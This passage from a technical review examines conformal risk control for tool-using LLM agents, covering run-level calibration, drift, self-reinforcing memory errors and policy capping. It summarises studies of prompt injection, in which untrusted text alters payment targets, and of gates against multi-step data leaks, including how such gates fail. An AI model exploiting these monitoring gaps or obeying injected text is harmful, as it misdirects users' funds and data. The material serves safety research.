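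Gathering this evidence takes time. With a 10 percent target and the largest stake the method allows, a pass raises the wealth by 5.6 percent and a failure halves it. To keep the total error probability across the 15 thresholds at 5 percent, the wealth must reach about 490, which takes at least 115 passes, even with no failures. The theorem also adds to the target a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. It assumes that failures become more common as the threshold loosens.

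The failure rate among released answers never rose above the target in 480 replayed streams from eight question sets, or in 100 streams from five models that the team kept fine-tuning during the test. In 160 streams with deliberately unfavourable orderings, the rate again stayed within the target, but in 9 of the 16 settings the system released nothing. The abstract's description of the method as "non-refusing" in every test is therefore overstated. The practical benefit also depends on when the check runs, because if it is fast enough to run before release, the hospital can withhold every answer that fails. The theory does not cover an AI judge that makes mistakes.

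Saeed and colleagues study models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as where to route a support ticket, and may decline to answer. They test thresholds for answering on labelled cases, from strict to permissive, and stop at the first one that fails. A threshold passes if an upper confidence bound on the error rate among answered cases is below the target. With a 10 percent target and 90 percent confidence, a threshold can't pass if the model answers fewer than 22 of the labelled cases, even if every answer is right. The guarantee holds for conditions like those in the labelled data, and the researchers state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

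The team tested such shifts in 27 combinations of shifted data and training run. The full system's error rate exceeded the 10 percent target 4 times with Qwen3-0.6B and 6 times with Qwen3-4B. The team also ran several detectors on streams of decisions. When some kinds of cases became much more common, methods based on the model's confidence or on text embeddings detected almost nothing. A test that compared how often the model chose each option detected 95 to 99 percent of the strongest such shifts. Simulations set its threshold to allow at most 5 percent false alarms, but the rates on new streams were 6 and 10 percent. A threshold from Ville's inequality avoids this problem because it needs no simulation.

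After an alarm, the system switches to its strictest certified threshold. On MMLU exam questions, the switch reduced the share of streams above the target from 98 to 44 percent with the smaller model, but only from 100 to 84 percent with the larger one. On a set of customer requests that often matched none of the options, the switch raised the smaller model's share from 20 to 38 percent. The model answered fewer requests, but those it still answered were no safer.

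The team then retrained the models on labelled data from the new conditions and certified new thresholds, using 160 cases for each. The smaller model could now answer 44.5 percent of the customer requests, with an error rate of 4.5 percent. It answered only about five of 400 financial news items and got two wrong. No threshold passed for banking questions, so it answered none. On its original tasks, its error rate was 11.6 percent, above the target that the new threshold was supposed to guarantee.

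## Should an agent be calibrated on its answers, its tool calls or its whole runs?

Before calibrating an agent that writes free text and chooses its own tools, an operator must decide what counts as a case and what counts as a failure. A case can be the final answer, a single step or tool argument, or the whole run. Counting failures over the whole run is usually best, because harm can arise at any step, or only from several steps together. But the average failure rate over whole runs can hide frequent failures in a rare and dangerous kind of tool argument, and a system can keep that rate low by rejecting most runs.

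### Failures behind an acceptable answer

Suppose an employee asks for the maximum fill of tank 3 and the agent reads the page about tank 8, which happens to give the same limit of 9,000 litres. The answer is right, but the search failed, and the same mistake will produce a wrong answer once the two limits differ.

Opoku and Banahene describe such cases with two indicators. V is 1 if the final answer visibly fails, and U is 1 if something failed earlier, such as a search or a tool call. The run fails if either is 1, so

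P(accepted and failed) = P(accepted and V = 1) + P(accepted, V = 0 and U = 1).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, the system accepts 800. Of these, 40 have a visibly wrong answer and another 60 have an acceptable answer based on a wrong page or a misreading. As a share of all 1,000 runs, the risk is 4 percent if we count wrong answers and 10 percent if we count runs with either kind of error. Calibrating on answers controls only the 4 percent risk.

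The identity is true by definition, and its importance depends on whether the hidden failures matter to the operator. An answer that is correct by luck may do no harm. The hidden term matters more when "acceptable" means only that the answer looked fine to a judge who never saw the tool outputs.

The identity also concerns the loss, not the score, so an operator could keep a score based on the answer alone and still control the risk of whole runs, as long as the calibration labels count earlier failures too. But a score that ignores searches and tool calls would separate good runs from bad ones poorly, so the system would have to reject more runs.

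### One score for a run

ToolChain-CRC, the method that Opoku and Banahene propose, gives each step j a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1 while the agent is working. For a search this could be one minus the retrieval confidence, and for a tool call it could be an error flag. The run's score is

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T).

Scores of 0.10 for the search, 0.20 for the tool and 0.05 for the written answer give 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.316. The result is never higher than the sum of the step scores and never lower than the highest one, so one high step score is enough to make the run look risky.

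The formula would give the probability that some step fails if the step scores were true probabilities and the steps failed independently, but steps rarely fail independently. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026; not the Lin team that reweighted exam questions) illustrate the problem with a coin flip that decides both steps of a run. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, a confidence of 1/2 is correct for each. Multiplying the two gives 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 1/4, but the run never succeeds. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the team found that later steps were more likely to succeed when all the earlier ones had, so beyond the first few steps, multiplying the success rates underestimated the agent's reliability.

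The formula doesn't have to give a correct probability, because ToolChain-CRC's calibration uses the run's score only to rank runs. The system accepts a run if its score is at most λ, and the loss is 1 if the system accepts a run that failed. The operator sets λ by ordinary conformal risk control, which allows up to seven accepted failures among 100 calibration runs at α = 0.08. The steps within a run can depend on one another, because only whole runs have to be exchangeable.

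One drawback of the formula is that the run score rises with the number of steps. Four steps with a score of 0.05 each give a run score of 0.19, while twenty such steps give 0.64. If a tool update made the agent take more steps, the system would reject more runs even if no single step had become riskier.

### Why not guarantee each step?

A step-by-step guarantee is attractive when different vendors supply the components and nobody can calibrate them together. But if each of K steps can fail with probability up to α, the whole run can fail with probability up to Kα. The usual remedy is to allow each step a failure probability of only α/K. This works however the steps' failures depend on one another, but it makes each step's answer sets larger and requires more calibration data. To keep the run's failure probability to at most 10 percent, a one-step run needs at least nine calibration cases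 for a finite threshold. A three-step run needs at least 29 per step, and a twenty-step run needs at least 199 per step.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies how much an operator can gain by measuring how often steps fail on the same runs. The more their failures overlap, the fewer runs fail for the same step failure rates. With two steps, the failure rate of each and the overlap determine the run's failure rate exactly, but with three, the step failure rates and pairwise overlaps are not enough. Li constructs two cases in which every step fails half the time and every pair of steps fails together 27 percent of the time, yet the run fails 73 percent of the time in one and 96 percent in the other. An operator who needs the exact rate therefore has to check all the steps of the same runs.

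Auditing whole-run failures directly takes a large sample. Li tested a two-stage classifier of network traffic with six open-weight models and two datasets. The direct audit gave a bound 13.7 percent tighter than splitting the budget when the audit was large enough, but a worse bound when it was small. If the true failure rate is 7 percent, then by a standard approximation, about 900 audited runs are needed for a 95 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 10 percent.

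Calibrating a single step does not protect against drift either. When Li applied a classifier and its threshold to traffic from the other dataset, every answer set missed the correct category, even where the model's top choice was right 78 percent of the time. Almost all the sets were empty, so an operator would have noticed the problem without labels.

### What the live benchmark measured

Opoku and Banahene's main test used passages and questions from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension dataset. For each task, the agent retrieved a passage, used a counting tool if the task needed one, and checked whether the passage supported its answer. In the second half of the stream of tasks, retrieval became harder and more tasks needed the tool. The agent followed a fixed script and called no hosted language model, so the test covers search and tool failures better than a model's own mistakes.

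The target risk was 0.08. After the shift, calibrating on the final answer gave a risk of 0.355, and a fixed threshold on the whole-run score gave 0.229. The full method, which also gives more weight to similar calibration runs and is stricter when the effective sample size is small, gave 0.055.

This is weaker evidence for calibrating whole runs than it seems. Calibration on the prompt and retrieval alone had a risk of 0.145, lower than that of the fixed whole-run threshold, so most of the full method's advantage must come from its adjustments for drift. Calibration on answers failed here mainly because its threshold was out of date, and hidden failures explain little of its result. The final answer failed in 90.2 percent of the shifted tasks, so only an earlier step failed in at most 9.8 percent. At least 25.7 of the 35.5 points must therefore be accepted runs with wrong answers, which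 is three times the target.

A smaller test on SQuAD gives better evidence for calibrating on whole runs. After a shift, a fixed whole-run threshold had a risk of 0.010 and intervened in 55.0 percent of runs, while answer-only calibration had a risk of 0.122 and intervened in 58.8 percent. The whole-run threshold therefore let through far fewer failures without intervening more often. However, Opoku and Banahene designed this test so that unsupported answers could still look confident, which put answer-only calibration at a disadvantage.

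### Risk is not the failure rate among accepted runs

The full method met its target in the live benchmark by intervening in 86.4 percent of the shifted tasks and accepting the other 13.6 percent. The loss is zero whenever the system intervenes, so the risk of 0.055 is the share of all tasks in which the system accepted a failed run. Dividing 0.055 by 0.136 shows that *about 40 percent of the accepted runs failed*. With answer-only calibration, which accepted 43.6 percent of the tasks, 81 percent of the accepted runs failed. The paper doesn't report these failure rates, but they follow from its definition of the loss.

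The method did select better runs than chance would have. Searches failed in 91.4 percent of the shifted tasks, so at least 91 percent of randomly selected runs would have failed. But meeting the target doesn't require selecting better than chance, since a system that accepted 8 percent of tasks at random would also have met it.

A user who receives an answer will care more about the 40 percent failure rate among accepted runs. Lowering that rate to 8 percent while still accepting 13.6 percent of tasks would require a risk of about 0.011. Ordinary conformal risk control can't target the failure rate directly because that rate, like the share of false claims in an answer, isn't monotone. The selective methods of Khosravi and Huo and of Saeed and colleagues, described in the previous section, control an error rate among the answers they release, but they can release nothing at all.

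### An assumed limit on drift

ToolChain-CRC's theorem for drift compares the features of current runs with those of the weighted calibration runs. The features might describe the request, the retrieved text and the tool calls. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the average distance that one set of features would have to move to match the other. The theorem assumes a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that the risk changes by at most L for each unit of W. It then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

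risk under the new conditions ≤ α + L × W,

if the weighted risk in the calibration data is at most α − ε, where ε = √(ln(m/δ) / (2 × effective sample size)) and m is the number of candidate thresholds.

This condition is hard to meet. In the live benchmark, the mean effective sample size was about 321. With 100 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.05, for example, ε would be 0.11. The risk would have to be below 0.08 − 0.11, which is negative, so even a system that rejected every run couldn't meet the condition. The measured 0.055 is therefore better read as the result of one test than as a demonstration of the theorem.

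Nobody knows L or W in practice. Opoku and Banahene estimate L from past differences in failure rates between groups of runs with different features, and they replace W with the distance between average features. Two distributions can have the same average and still differ, so this can understate the drift. Nor can anyone tell from past runs how the risk will respond to a new kind of fault. In a separate stress test, the median estimated margin after the shift was 0.675. Added to the target, that allows a risk of about 75 percent, although the measured risk was 0.3 percent because the system rejected nearly every run. Opoku and Banahene recommend using the margin as a warning, not a certificate.

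Like the betting tests in the previous section, their alarm uses Ville's inequality to limit false alarms, but the evidence it accumulates is audited losses. It can therefore stop a run early only if a person or an automatic check has already established that a step failed. At the depot, a dipstick measurement would usually come too late for that.

A high run score also doesn't show where the error occurred. For a failed run, *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) uses calibration to select a stretch of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability. The operator can then return the agent to its state before that stretch.

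### Separate limits for different arguments

A payment call has several arguments, such as an account, an amount and a message. A document the agent has read may properly influence the message, but it should not determine where the money goes. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts arguments into types, including targets (such as accounts and recipients), credentials, commands and content. It counts a violation when untrusted text has changed an argument against the user's intent and the system lets the argument through.

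In their data, targets make up about 12 percent of all arguments. If the overall violation rate is limited to 1 percent, 10,000 arguments can include 100 violations. If all 100 fall on the 1,200 targets, the violation rate for targets is 8.3 percent. An operator who can limit only the overall rate would have to set the limit at 0.12 percent to guarantee that no more than 1 percent of targets are violations. In a test with a 10 percent overall limit, only 2.9 percent of all arguments were violations, but the system let through every target that someone had tried to change using untrusted text.

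This is the problem with marginal guarantees described at the start, and the remedy is again a separate threshold for each group. With n labelled arguments of a type, the smallest budget the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a 1 percent budget requires at least 99 of them. No calibration set had more than 22 credentials, so Rahman and colleagues pool credentials with targets and commands. The guarantee then covers only the pooled average, and credentials can again exceed the budget unnoticed.

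The team tested the method by replaying recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025 in AgentDojo, a test environment with banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. To simulate unfamiliar tools, they set thresholds on three of the task areas and applied them unchanged to the fourth, which gave 24 combinations of model and area. They set the budget for targets at 2 percent.

| Thresholds, unchanged for the new tools | Combinations within budget | Worst violation rate, % | Harmless arguments blocked or changed, % |
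|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold for all types | 14 of 24 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| One conformal threshold for all types | 12 of 24 | 5.0 | 38.6 |
| A fixed threshold for each type | 19 of 24 | 3.8 | 33.0 |
| A conformal threshold for each type | 24 of 24 | 1.5 | 42.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from grouping. Conformal calibration without grouping did slightly worse than a fixed threshold, while calibration within each type added five more combinations. The grouped version also interfered with a larger number of harmless arguments, so part of its advantage may be that it was stricter. The original guarantee doesn't cover the new tools, and the 24 successes are only test results.

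In eight other tests, which changed the model or the kind of untrusted text, the entire gain came from grouping by type. With unchanged thresholds, both grouped methods stayed within budget every time. A single threshold did so in 66 percent of cases without conformal calibration and in 58 percent with it. Conformal calibration helped once the team had labelled data from the new conditions. After the team reset the thresholds for each type, the conformal version met the budget in 97.5 percent of cases and the non-conformal version in 89.4 percent.

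The team also simulated gradual drift by adding increasing noise to the scores over nine stages. With recalibration, violations stayed between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. The results for a fixed threshold per type are inconsistent. In one analysis, violations were 0.5 to 1.0 percent at every stage, but in another they exceeded the 2 percent budget once the total variation distance reached about 0.41. These results could both be true if the stage averages hide a few badly affected cases. The distance predicted violations poorly, with a correlation of only 0.10, so I would hesitate to use 0.41 as a signal for recalibration. The worst-case bound is even less helpful because it adds the distance to the budget, which allows 43 percent violations at 0.41.

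The agents completed far fewer tasks with this protection. Without any defence, they completed 35.1 percent of tasks. With conformal thresholds for each type, they completed 9.9 percent if the system rejected every call with a suspicious argument, and 25.2 percent if it restored the argument to a trusted value instead. With a simpler check of each argument, based on an earlier defence called PACT and without conformal calibration, they completed 27.2 and 32.3 percent respectively. These figures come from recordings, and a live agent might find another way to finish after a rejection.

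The choice of denominator also matters here. In these tests, untrusted text contained attempts to change 85 to 94 percent of the targets. If only 1 percent of targets were attacked, a system that let every change through would still meet a 2 percent budget. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe a version that calibrates only on attacked arguments.

Even perfect control of arguments wouldn't stop an agent from choosing the wrong tool or making calls in the wrong order. It also wouldn't catch the error from the depot's gauge update, because the agent's argument is correct (it asks for the right tank) and the reading that comes back is wrong.

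### Harm from several steps together

Some harm can't be found in any single step. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. Each action may be permissible, but together they leak private data.

Their basic method, CARB, scores every action before the agent carries it out and stops the run at the first score above λ. A ledger records whether any of several specified kinds of harm occurred before the stop. The loss is 1 if one did, even if the agent later repaired the damage. A higher λ lets the run continue longer, which can add harm to the ledger but never remove it, so the loss is monotone in λ. The operator replays recorded runs at each λ and applies ordinary conformal risk control. Like ToolChain-CRC, the method requires exchangeability only across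 runs.

The two methods treat irreversible actions differently. Suppose the agent overfills tank 3 at its third step and the system rejects the run at the sixth. ToolChain-CRC assigns zero loss because the system did not accept the run, while CARB counts the spill if its ledger includes spills as a kind of harm. CARB's loss is better for an agent that acts in the world.

Yu and colleagues also show why counting harmful steps is misleading. One harmful action in a run of twenty steps is a rate of only 5 percent, even though the run caused harm. They recorded 984 AgentDojo runs from each of two models with 14 billion parameters. Without a gate, 13.3 percent of the Qwen2.5 runs and 22.5 percent of the Qwen3 runs caused harm. The table shows the results of calibrating on the rate of harmful steps.

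| Model | Budget, % | Harmful steps, % | Runs with harm, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 10 | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3 | 5 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3 | 10 | 4.4 | 22.5 |

The step-based gate kept the rate of harmful steps within budget in every setting, but in three of the four settings as many runs caused harm as without a gate. Calibrating on the ledger kept the average share of harmful runs below the budget in all four. The comparison is imperfect because the step-based gate scored each action without its history, and no one has independently checked the ledger for mistakes.

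Ledger calibration could also stop far more runs than necessary. With Qwen3 and a 5 percent budget, the gate stopped about 99 percent of runs, although a perfect gate would have needed to stop fewer than 20 percent.

To reduce unnecessary stops, G-CARB gives the scorer only the earlier records linked to the proposed action, such as by a shared identifier or copied text. At intermediate budgets, this roughly halved the number of records and generally let the agents complete more tasks than the full history did. But a random selection of the same size did about as well. The scorer adds points for private records even when they are unrelated to the action, so leaving out almost any of them can prevent a false alarm. The links did matter in artificial runs built to contain misleading records. In those, the gate stopped a third of the harmless runs when the scorer used the full history, two thirds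 when it used random records and none when it used linked ones.

Yu and colleagues kept a threshold fixed while removing information from the scorer's input, though they didn't test it under ordinary drift. The gate stopped every leak when the input contained either the identifiers or the copied text, and none when both were missing. A tool update that dropped identifiers and reworded results could disable the gate in the same way, even if the agent's behavior didn't change.

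### Choosing a unit

The table compares the units for an operator who keeps the threshold fixed. Its last column describes a change that affects only one tool.

| Unit | Labels needed | Failures it can miss | Effect of a change in one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | One verdict per answer | Lucky or plausible answers, and harm done along the way | Overall risk rises by at most the share of runs that use the tool |
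| Tool arguments by type | A verdict per argument, with enough of each type | Wrong results, wrong tools and harm from several steps | Unaffected types keep their guarantee, others may lose it entirely |
| Whole run, accepted or rejected | Verdicts on all the steps of each run | Harm done before a rejection, and rare failures lost in the average | Same limit as for answers |
| Run up to the stopping point | Recorded runs without a gate, with all harmful events marked | Harm that the ledger does not define | Same limit as for answers |

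At the depot, where 15 percent of questions need the gauge, that limit is 15 percentage points. If gauge calls had their own threshold, it could lose its guarantee completely after a faulty update, but the guarantees for other calls would still hold. A finer unit therefore makes drift easier to locate and a coarser one limits its effect on the average, but both still require new labels.

An operator can combine the units, for instance by limiting harm over whole runs and setting a stricter risk limit for the amount in every pump command. The labels for the stricter limit may be hard to get. CARB's calibration needs recordings of runs that nobody stopped, and the depot would have to simulate them because it can hardly let its agent spill fuel. If it used real transfers instead and had labels for only ten, the lowest risk limit it could guarantee would be 1/11, or about 9 percent.

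## What if the agent's own actions cause the drift?

The fill limit, the search ranking and the gauge all changed for reasons unrelated to the agent. But an agent can also change the cases it sees next, by writing to the documents it searches, altering the state of a tool or causing people to behave differently. A new threshold changes when the agent acts, and those actions change the cases that follow. The threshold is then out of date, because it was calibrated on earlier cases. Recalibrating may not solve the problem, since the next threshold changes the agent's actions again.

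### An agent that reads its own notes

Suppose the depot's agent saves a note in the document collection whenever its answer set contains exactly one answer. A user asks for the maximum fill of tank 3, but the agent reads the page about tank 8 and saves "Tank 3: maximum 7,000 litres". The next search for tank 3 finds this note, so the agent becomes more confident in the wrong answer and saves another note repeating it. When misses become common, the operator recalibrates and the threshold rises. Answer sets now contain a single answer less often, so the agent saves fewer notes and the collection grows more slowly than it did when the operator gathered the calibration cases.

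*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured a loop of this kind on BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The agent judged whether each of its queries was right and stored the query with that verdict. For each new question, it saw similar old queries and their verdicts, but never the correct answers. Its error rate rose by about 3.8 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of wrong queries among those it trusted. A simple model of the loop predicted that this share would settle at 45 percent, while a calculation without feedback gave 28 percent. The actual figure was 42 percent.

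If the depot's agent were equally sensitive to its notes, the effect would be smaller but still noticeable. Suppose it fails on 10 percent of questions when no notes are wrong, and saves notes for all its right answers and half its wrong ones. Without feedback, 5.3 percent of the notes would be wrong. With feedback, that share settles at 6.7 percent and the failure rate at 12.5 percent.

The memory still improved the agent's accuracy on BIRD, from 52.4 percent without it to 54.0 percent with it. Correcting the inflated verdicts raised accuracy to 56.9 percent. Questions that resemble earlier failures may also simply be harder, which could explain part of the measured sensitivity.

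Deleting a wrong note does not necessarily remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the records of runs the note influenced remain, and the agent may derive the same wrong rule from them again. They found links between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, agents that stored their own rules alongside records of past runs succeeded less often than agents that stored only the records. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) also finds that lessons written into memory one after another accumulate errors, even when each lesson helped on the task it came from. These studies measured success rates, not coverage, but a threshold calibrated before the notes existed would not account for such failures.

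### Feedback covariate shift

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, gave this kind of drift a precise definition. Data show *feedback covariate shift* if they arise in three steps:

1. The existing cases are independent draws from one distribution.
2. Those cases determine a new distribution of inputs.
3. The next input comes from the new distribution, while the relation between input and correct outcome stays the same.

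Their example is a protein engineer who measures how brightly some proteins glow, trains a model on the results, and then makes the protein with the highest predicted brightness. That prediction is probably too high, because choosing the highest prediction favours proteins whose brightness the model overestimates.

The likelihood-ratio weights described earlier require the new distribution to be independent of the calibration cases. This holds if the depot hires trainees, because they ask the same questions whichever cases were in the calibration set. It doesn't hold for the protein engineer, who would have chosen a different protein if the measurements had come out differently. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore calculate each case's weight from the probability that the design procedure would have chosen it after learning from all the others. This restores the coverage guarantee for a single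 round of design, if the engineer can calculate those probabilities.

The depot's notes can meet the condition in step 3 if the input includes all the text the agent reads, because a false note doesn't change the real limit of tank 3. But pumping fuel changes the correct answer to "How full is tank 3?", so for that question the input would also have to include a reliable reading of the tank.

### Weights for any distribution

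Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) went further in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proving that suitable weights exist for any joint distribution of the cases that has a probability density. As in the earlier proofs, we imagine knowing all the cases but not which one is new.

Suppose a cautious version of the depot's agent answers from the manual 90 percent of the time and from its notes 10 percent. A newer version uses the manual 20 percent of the time and the notes 80 percent. We have one run from each version, and know only that one used the manual and the other the notes. The probability that the cautious version used the manual and the newer one the notes is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The probability of the reverse is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The run that used the notes therefore came from the newer version with probability 0.72/0.74, or about 97 percent, which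 is its weight. If the newer version learned from the first run, we have to calculate its probabilities separately for each possible order of the runs.

With 100 calibration cases and one new case, there are about 10¹⁶⁰ possible orders. The calculation also requires the joint density of the cases, which operators seldom know. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier argument that any repair requires extra information. After the gauge update, an operator who knew the density would already know how often each answer was correct.

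The problem is easier when only the agent's choices have changed. The relation between inputs and outcomes then contributes the same factor to every ordering of the data and cancels out, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's choices. Prinster and colleagues used this to derive practical approximations for several rounds of feedback. These approximations kept coverage at its target when existing methods failed, both in simulated protein design and in tests where a model chose which examples to have labelled.

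### Conformal policy control, step by step

An operator can also limit the feedback, instead of only correcting for it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do this through the agent's *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses each action in each situation:

1. Start with a safe policy whose risk is at most α, and record its actions and their losses.
2. Train a new policy in any way.
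3. Combine the two by capping the new policy. For action a in situation x, the capped policy's probability is proportional to the smaller of π_new(a | x) and β × π_safe(a | x). A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.
4. Try values of β from the smallest upwards. For each, weight the recorded losses by how much more often the capped policy would choose those actions, and assume the worst possible loss for the next action. Keep the last β before the estimated risk exceeds α.
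5. To act, draw an action from the safe policy and accept it with probability π_new/(β × π_safe), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. Repeat until one is accepted. (With a large β it is faster to draw from the new policy.)

Suppose the cautious version at the depot is the safe policy and has completed 1,000 runs. Of the 900 that used the manual, 18 failed, and of the 100 that used the notes, 20 failed. Its overall failure rate is 3.8 percent. The newer version uses the notes in 80 percent of runs, so its estimated failure rate is 0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 20 = 16.4 percent. For a limit of 10 percent, the largest permissible β is about 1.47. With that β, the agent uses its notes in 42 percent of runs.

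An operator might prefer to estimate the risk of many policies and deploy the boldest one that looks safe. This favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate. Conformal policy control includes the choice of β in its analysis and guarantees

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss. The number ε measures instability. It bounds the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 0.10, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 14.5 percent. The theorem requires the exact weights, whereas the practical algorithm treats all past policies as a single mixture.

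It also requires that situations keep arriving from the same distribution. The 20 percent failure rate for notes came from a collection that the cautious version had written. If the newer version adds worse notes, this rate rises, and no weighting of the old runs can show it. *The method corrects for changes in what the agent chooses, but not for what those choices do to its surroundings.*

Neither of the two experiments on feedback used tools. In the first, a model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, including one on robot arms, and some records were off limits. The share of forbidden choices stayed near its limit of 20 percent, and the model's predictions were sometimes better than without the limit. In the second, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in an artificial version of molecular design. Without control, more than 80 percent of its proposals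 soon became infeasible. Control kept this share near the chosen limit. It also slightly improved the results in some settings, but only with limits above 60 percent, which would be far too loose for safety-critical equipment such as a fuel pump. A third experiment filtered claims in medical answers and involved no feedback.

### When the average is not enough

The conformal policy control guarantee, like the basic conformal guarantee, holds on average over calibration sets. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) object that the policy chosen from one particular set may still be too risky. Their method aims to limit the probability of deploying a policy with risk above α to at most δ in each round.

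Guo and colleagues approximate the weights using a table with one row per past policy and one column per case. Each entry is the probability that the policy gives to the action recorded in that case. They rescale the rows and columns repeatedly until each adds up to 1. The last row then gives the approximate probability that each case is the new one. For the two runs in the example above, this gives 86 percent instead of the exact 97, but they found only small errors in their own tests.

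They then add a safety margin to every candidate policy's estimated risk. The margin has to cover the largest underestimate among the candidates, because the operator will choose from them after seeing the estimates. They set its size by simulating random errors. If no candidate's estimated risk plus the margin is below α, the safe policy stays in place.

This guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of cases grows, so an operator with 100 cases has no exact bound. It also assumes a fixed, finite list of candidates, a minimum probability for every action, and policies that eventually stabilize.

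In tests on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and SafetyBench, a set of safety questions for language models, the method had the lowest risk of those compared and met its limit about as often as intended. But lower risk than required can just mean more caution, and the SafetyBench test had no feedback loop because the sequence of models was fixed beforehand. The advantage over the average guarantee was clearest in medical claim filtering, a test without drift, where the rule from conformal policy control did not reliably keep the share of false claims within the limit for individual calibration sets.

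### Methods from robotics

Robots face the same loop when people or other vehicles react to them. A car may predict a pedestrian's path and keep a safety distance large enough to cover 90 percent of past prediction errors. If calibration shows small errors, the car drives closer, and the pedestrian steps aside, which makes the prediction wrong.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle this by bounding the reaction. Let q be the threshold from the latest runs, and suppose that changing the car's plan by one unit can move the pedestrian by at most c. No score can then rise by more than c times the change in the plan, so the next safety distance r must satisfy

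r ≥ q + c × (change in the plan).

The change in the plan depends in turn on r. Solving for r requires a number κ, which bounds how much the scores can change per unit change in the safety distance. If κ is below 1 and q is smaller than the current distance, the next distance is (q + κ × current distance)/(1 + κ). In a drone simulation, the current distance was 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next distance was 3.82 metres. After five updates, the distance was about 1 metre.

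Even before the loop settles, each update is safe with high probability, provided the bound on reactions is correct. In the simulated pedestrian test, this method kept coverage at its 90 percent target, while recalibrating each time without the extra margin gave coverage near zero in the early rounds. The drone test was less demanding, because the other drones already avoided collisions and every method kept all flights safe. The proof that the distance settles requires κ below one third, so it does not cover the drone test, but the distance still settled there.

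Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, instead repeat calibration and deployment until the threshold stops changing. Each round mixes the old and new thresholds to avoid large jumps. The process converges if the threshold's sensitivity to the data, multiplied by the data's sensitivity to the threshold, is below 1. With a product of 0.5 and 80 percent of the weight on the new threshold, the gap to the final threshold shrinks by at least 40 percent each round, so after four rounds it is at most about 13 percent of its original size. The safety guarantee applies only after the threshold has converged.

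The table shows how often simulated vehicles left their predicted regions, in percent.

| Test | Target | Calibrated once | Calibrated repeatedly | Predictor also retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 15 | 0.3 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Three vehicles | 10 | 40.4 | 11.0 | 7.1 |

Feedback made the single calibration far too cautious in one test and far too optimistic in the other, so an operator can't assume that its errors will be on the cautious side. The thresholds can also settle only temporarily. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, they began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

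Other researchers study such equilibria under the name "performative prediction", meaning prediction that changes the data it predicts. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) extends this work to conformal risk control. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², where L measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model. Compared with L = 0, this means about four times as many cases at L = 0.5 and a hundred times as many at L = 0.9.

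### Which assumptions could a language agent meet?

Weighting a run requires the probability of each action the agent took. An operator running an open-weight model can calculate the probability of a tool call by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. But if the model reasons first, many lines of reasoning can lead to the same call, and their probabilities can't all be added up exactly. A company that hosts a model may not disclose the probabilities at all. Even when the probabilities are available, long runs make the weights extreme. If a new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of twenty steps, the whole run has a weight of about 38.

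Capping a single decision with few options is more practical. A small component could choose at random among the manual, the notes and a person, and record the probability of each choice.

*A safe policy.* An agent that hands every case to a person is safe, but it never starts a pump. Any β times zero is zero, so the capped policy never starts one either. To learn about pumping, the safe policy must sometimes pump, which brings back the danger of random trials with irreversible actions. (The depot's filter also decides which outcomes the operator sees, the problem of selective labelling described earlier.)

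*Bounded reactions.* A pedestrian can move only so far in a second, but there is no comparable limit on how much an open tool's output can change. Changing "tank 3" to "tank 8" in a query alters one character and brings up a different page. Users and attackers may also react strongly to a small change in an agent's behaviour. If runs do not affect each other, a cruder bound still applies. A new policy that controls 5 percent of runs can raise the overall failure rate by at most 5 percentage points. This bound fails if runs share notes, because one wrong note can affect many later runs.

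The depot can keep the agent's surroundings stable because it can control what the agent writes. It could store new notes in a separate folder that the agent can't search, check them in batches, and collect fresh labelled runs after adding each batch to the searchable collection. The collection stays the same between batches, so the agent can't cause drift by this route. Each batch creates a new configuration, which needs its own certificate.

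Someone still has to check the notes, and asking another language model may not help much. Asadolahi and colleagues used other models to regrade an agent's stored answers to factual questions. The best one raised the correlation between grades and correctness only from 0.22 to 0.32, because its mistakes resembled the agent's. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. At the depot, a checker would compare each note with the manual, and someone would inspect the tank when the manual may be out of date.
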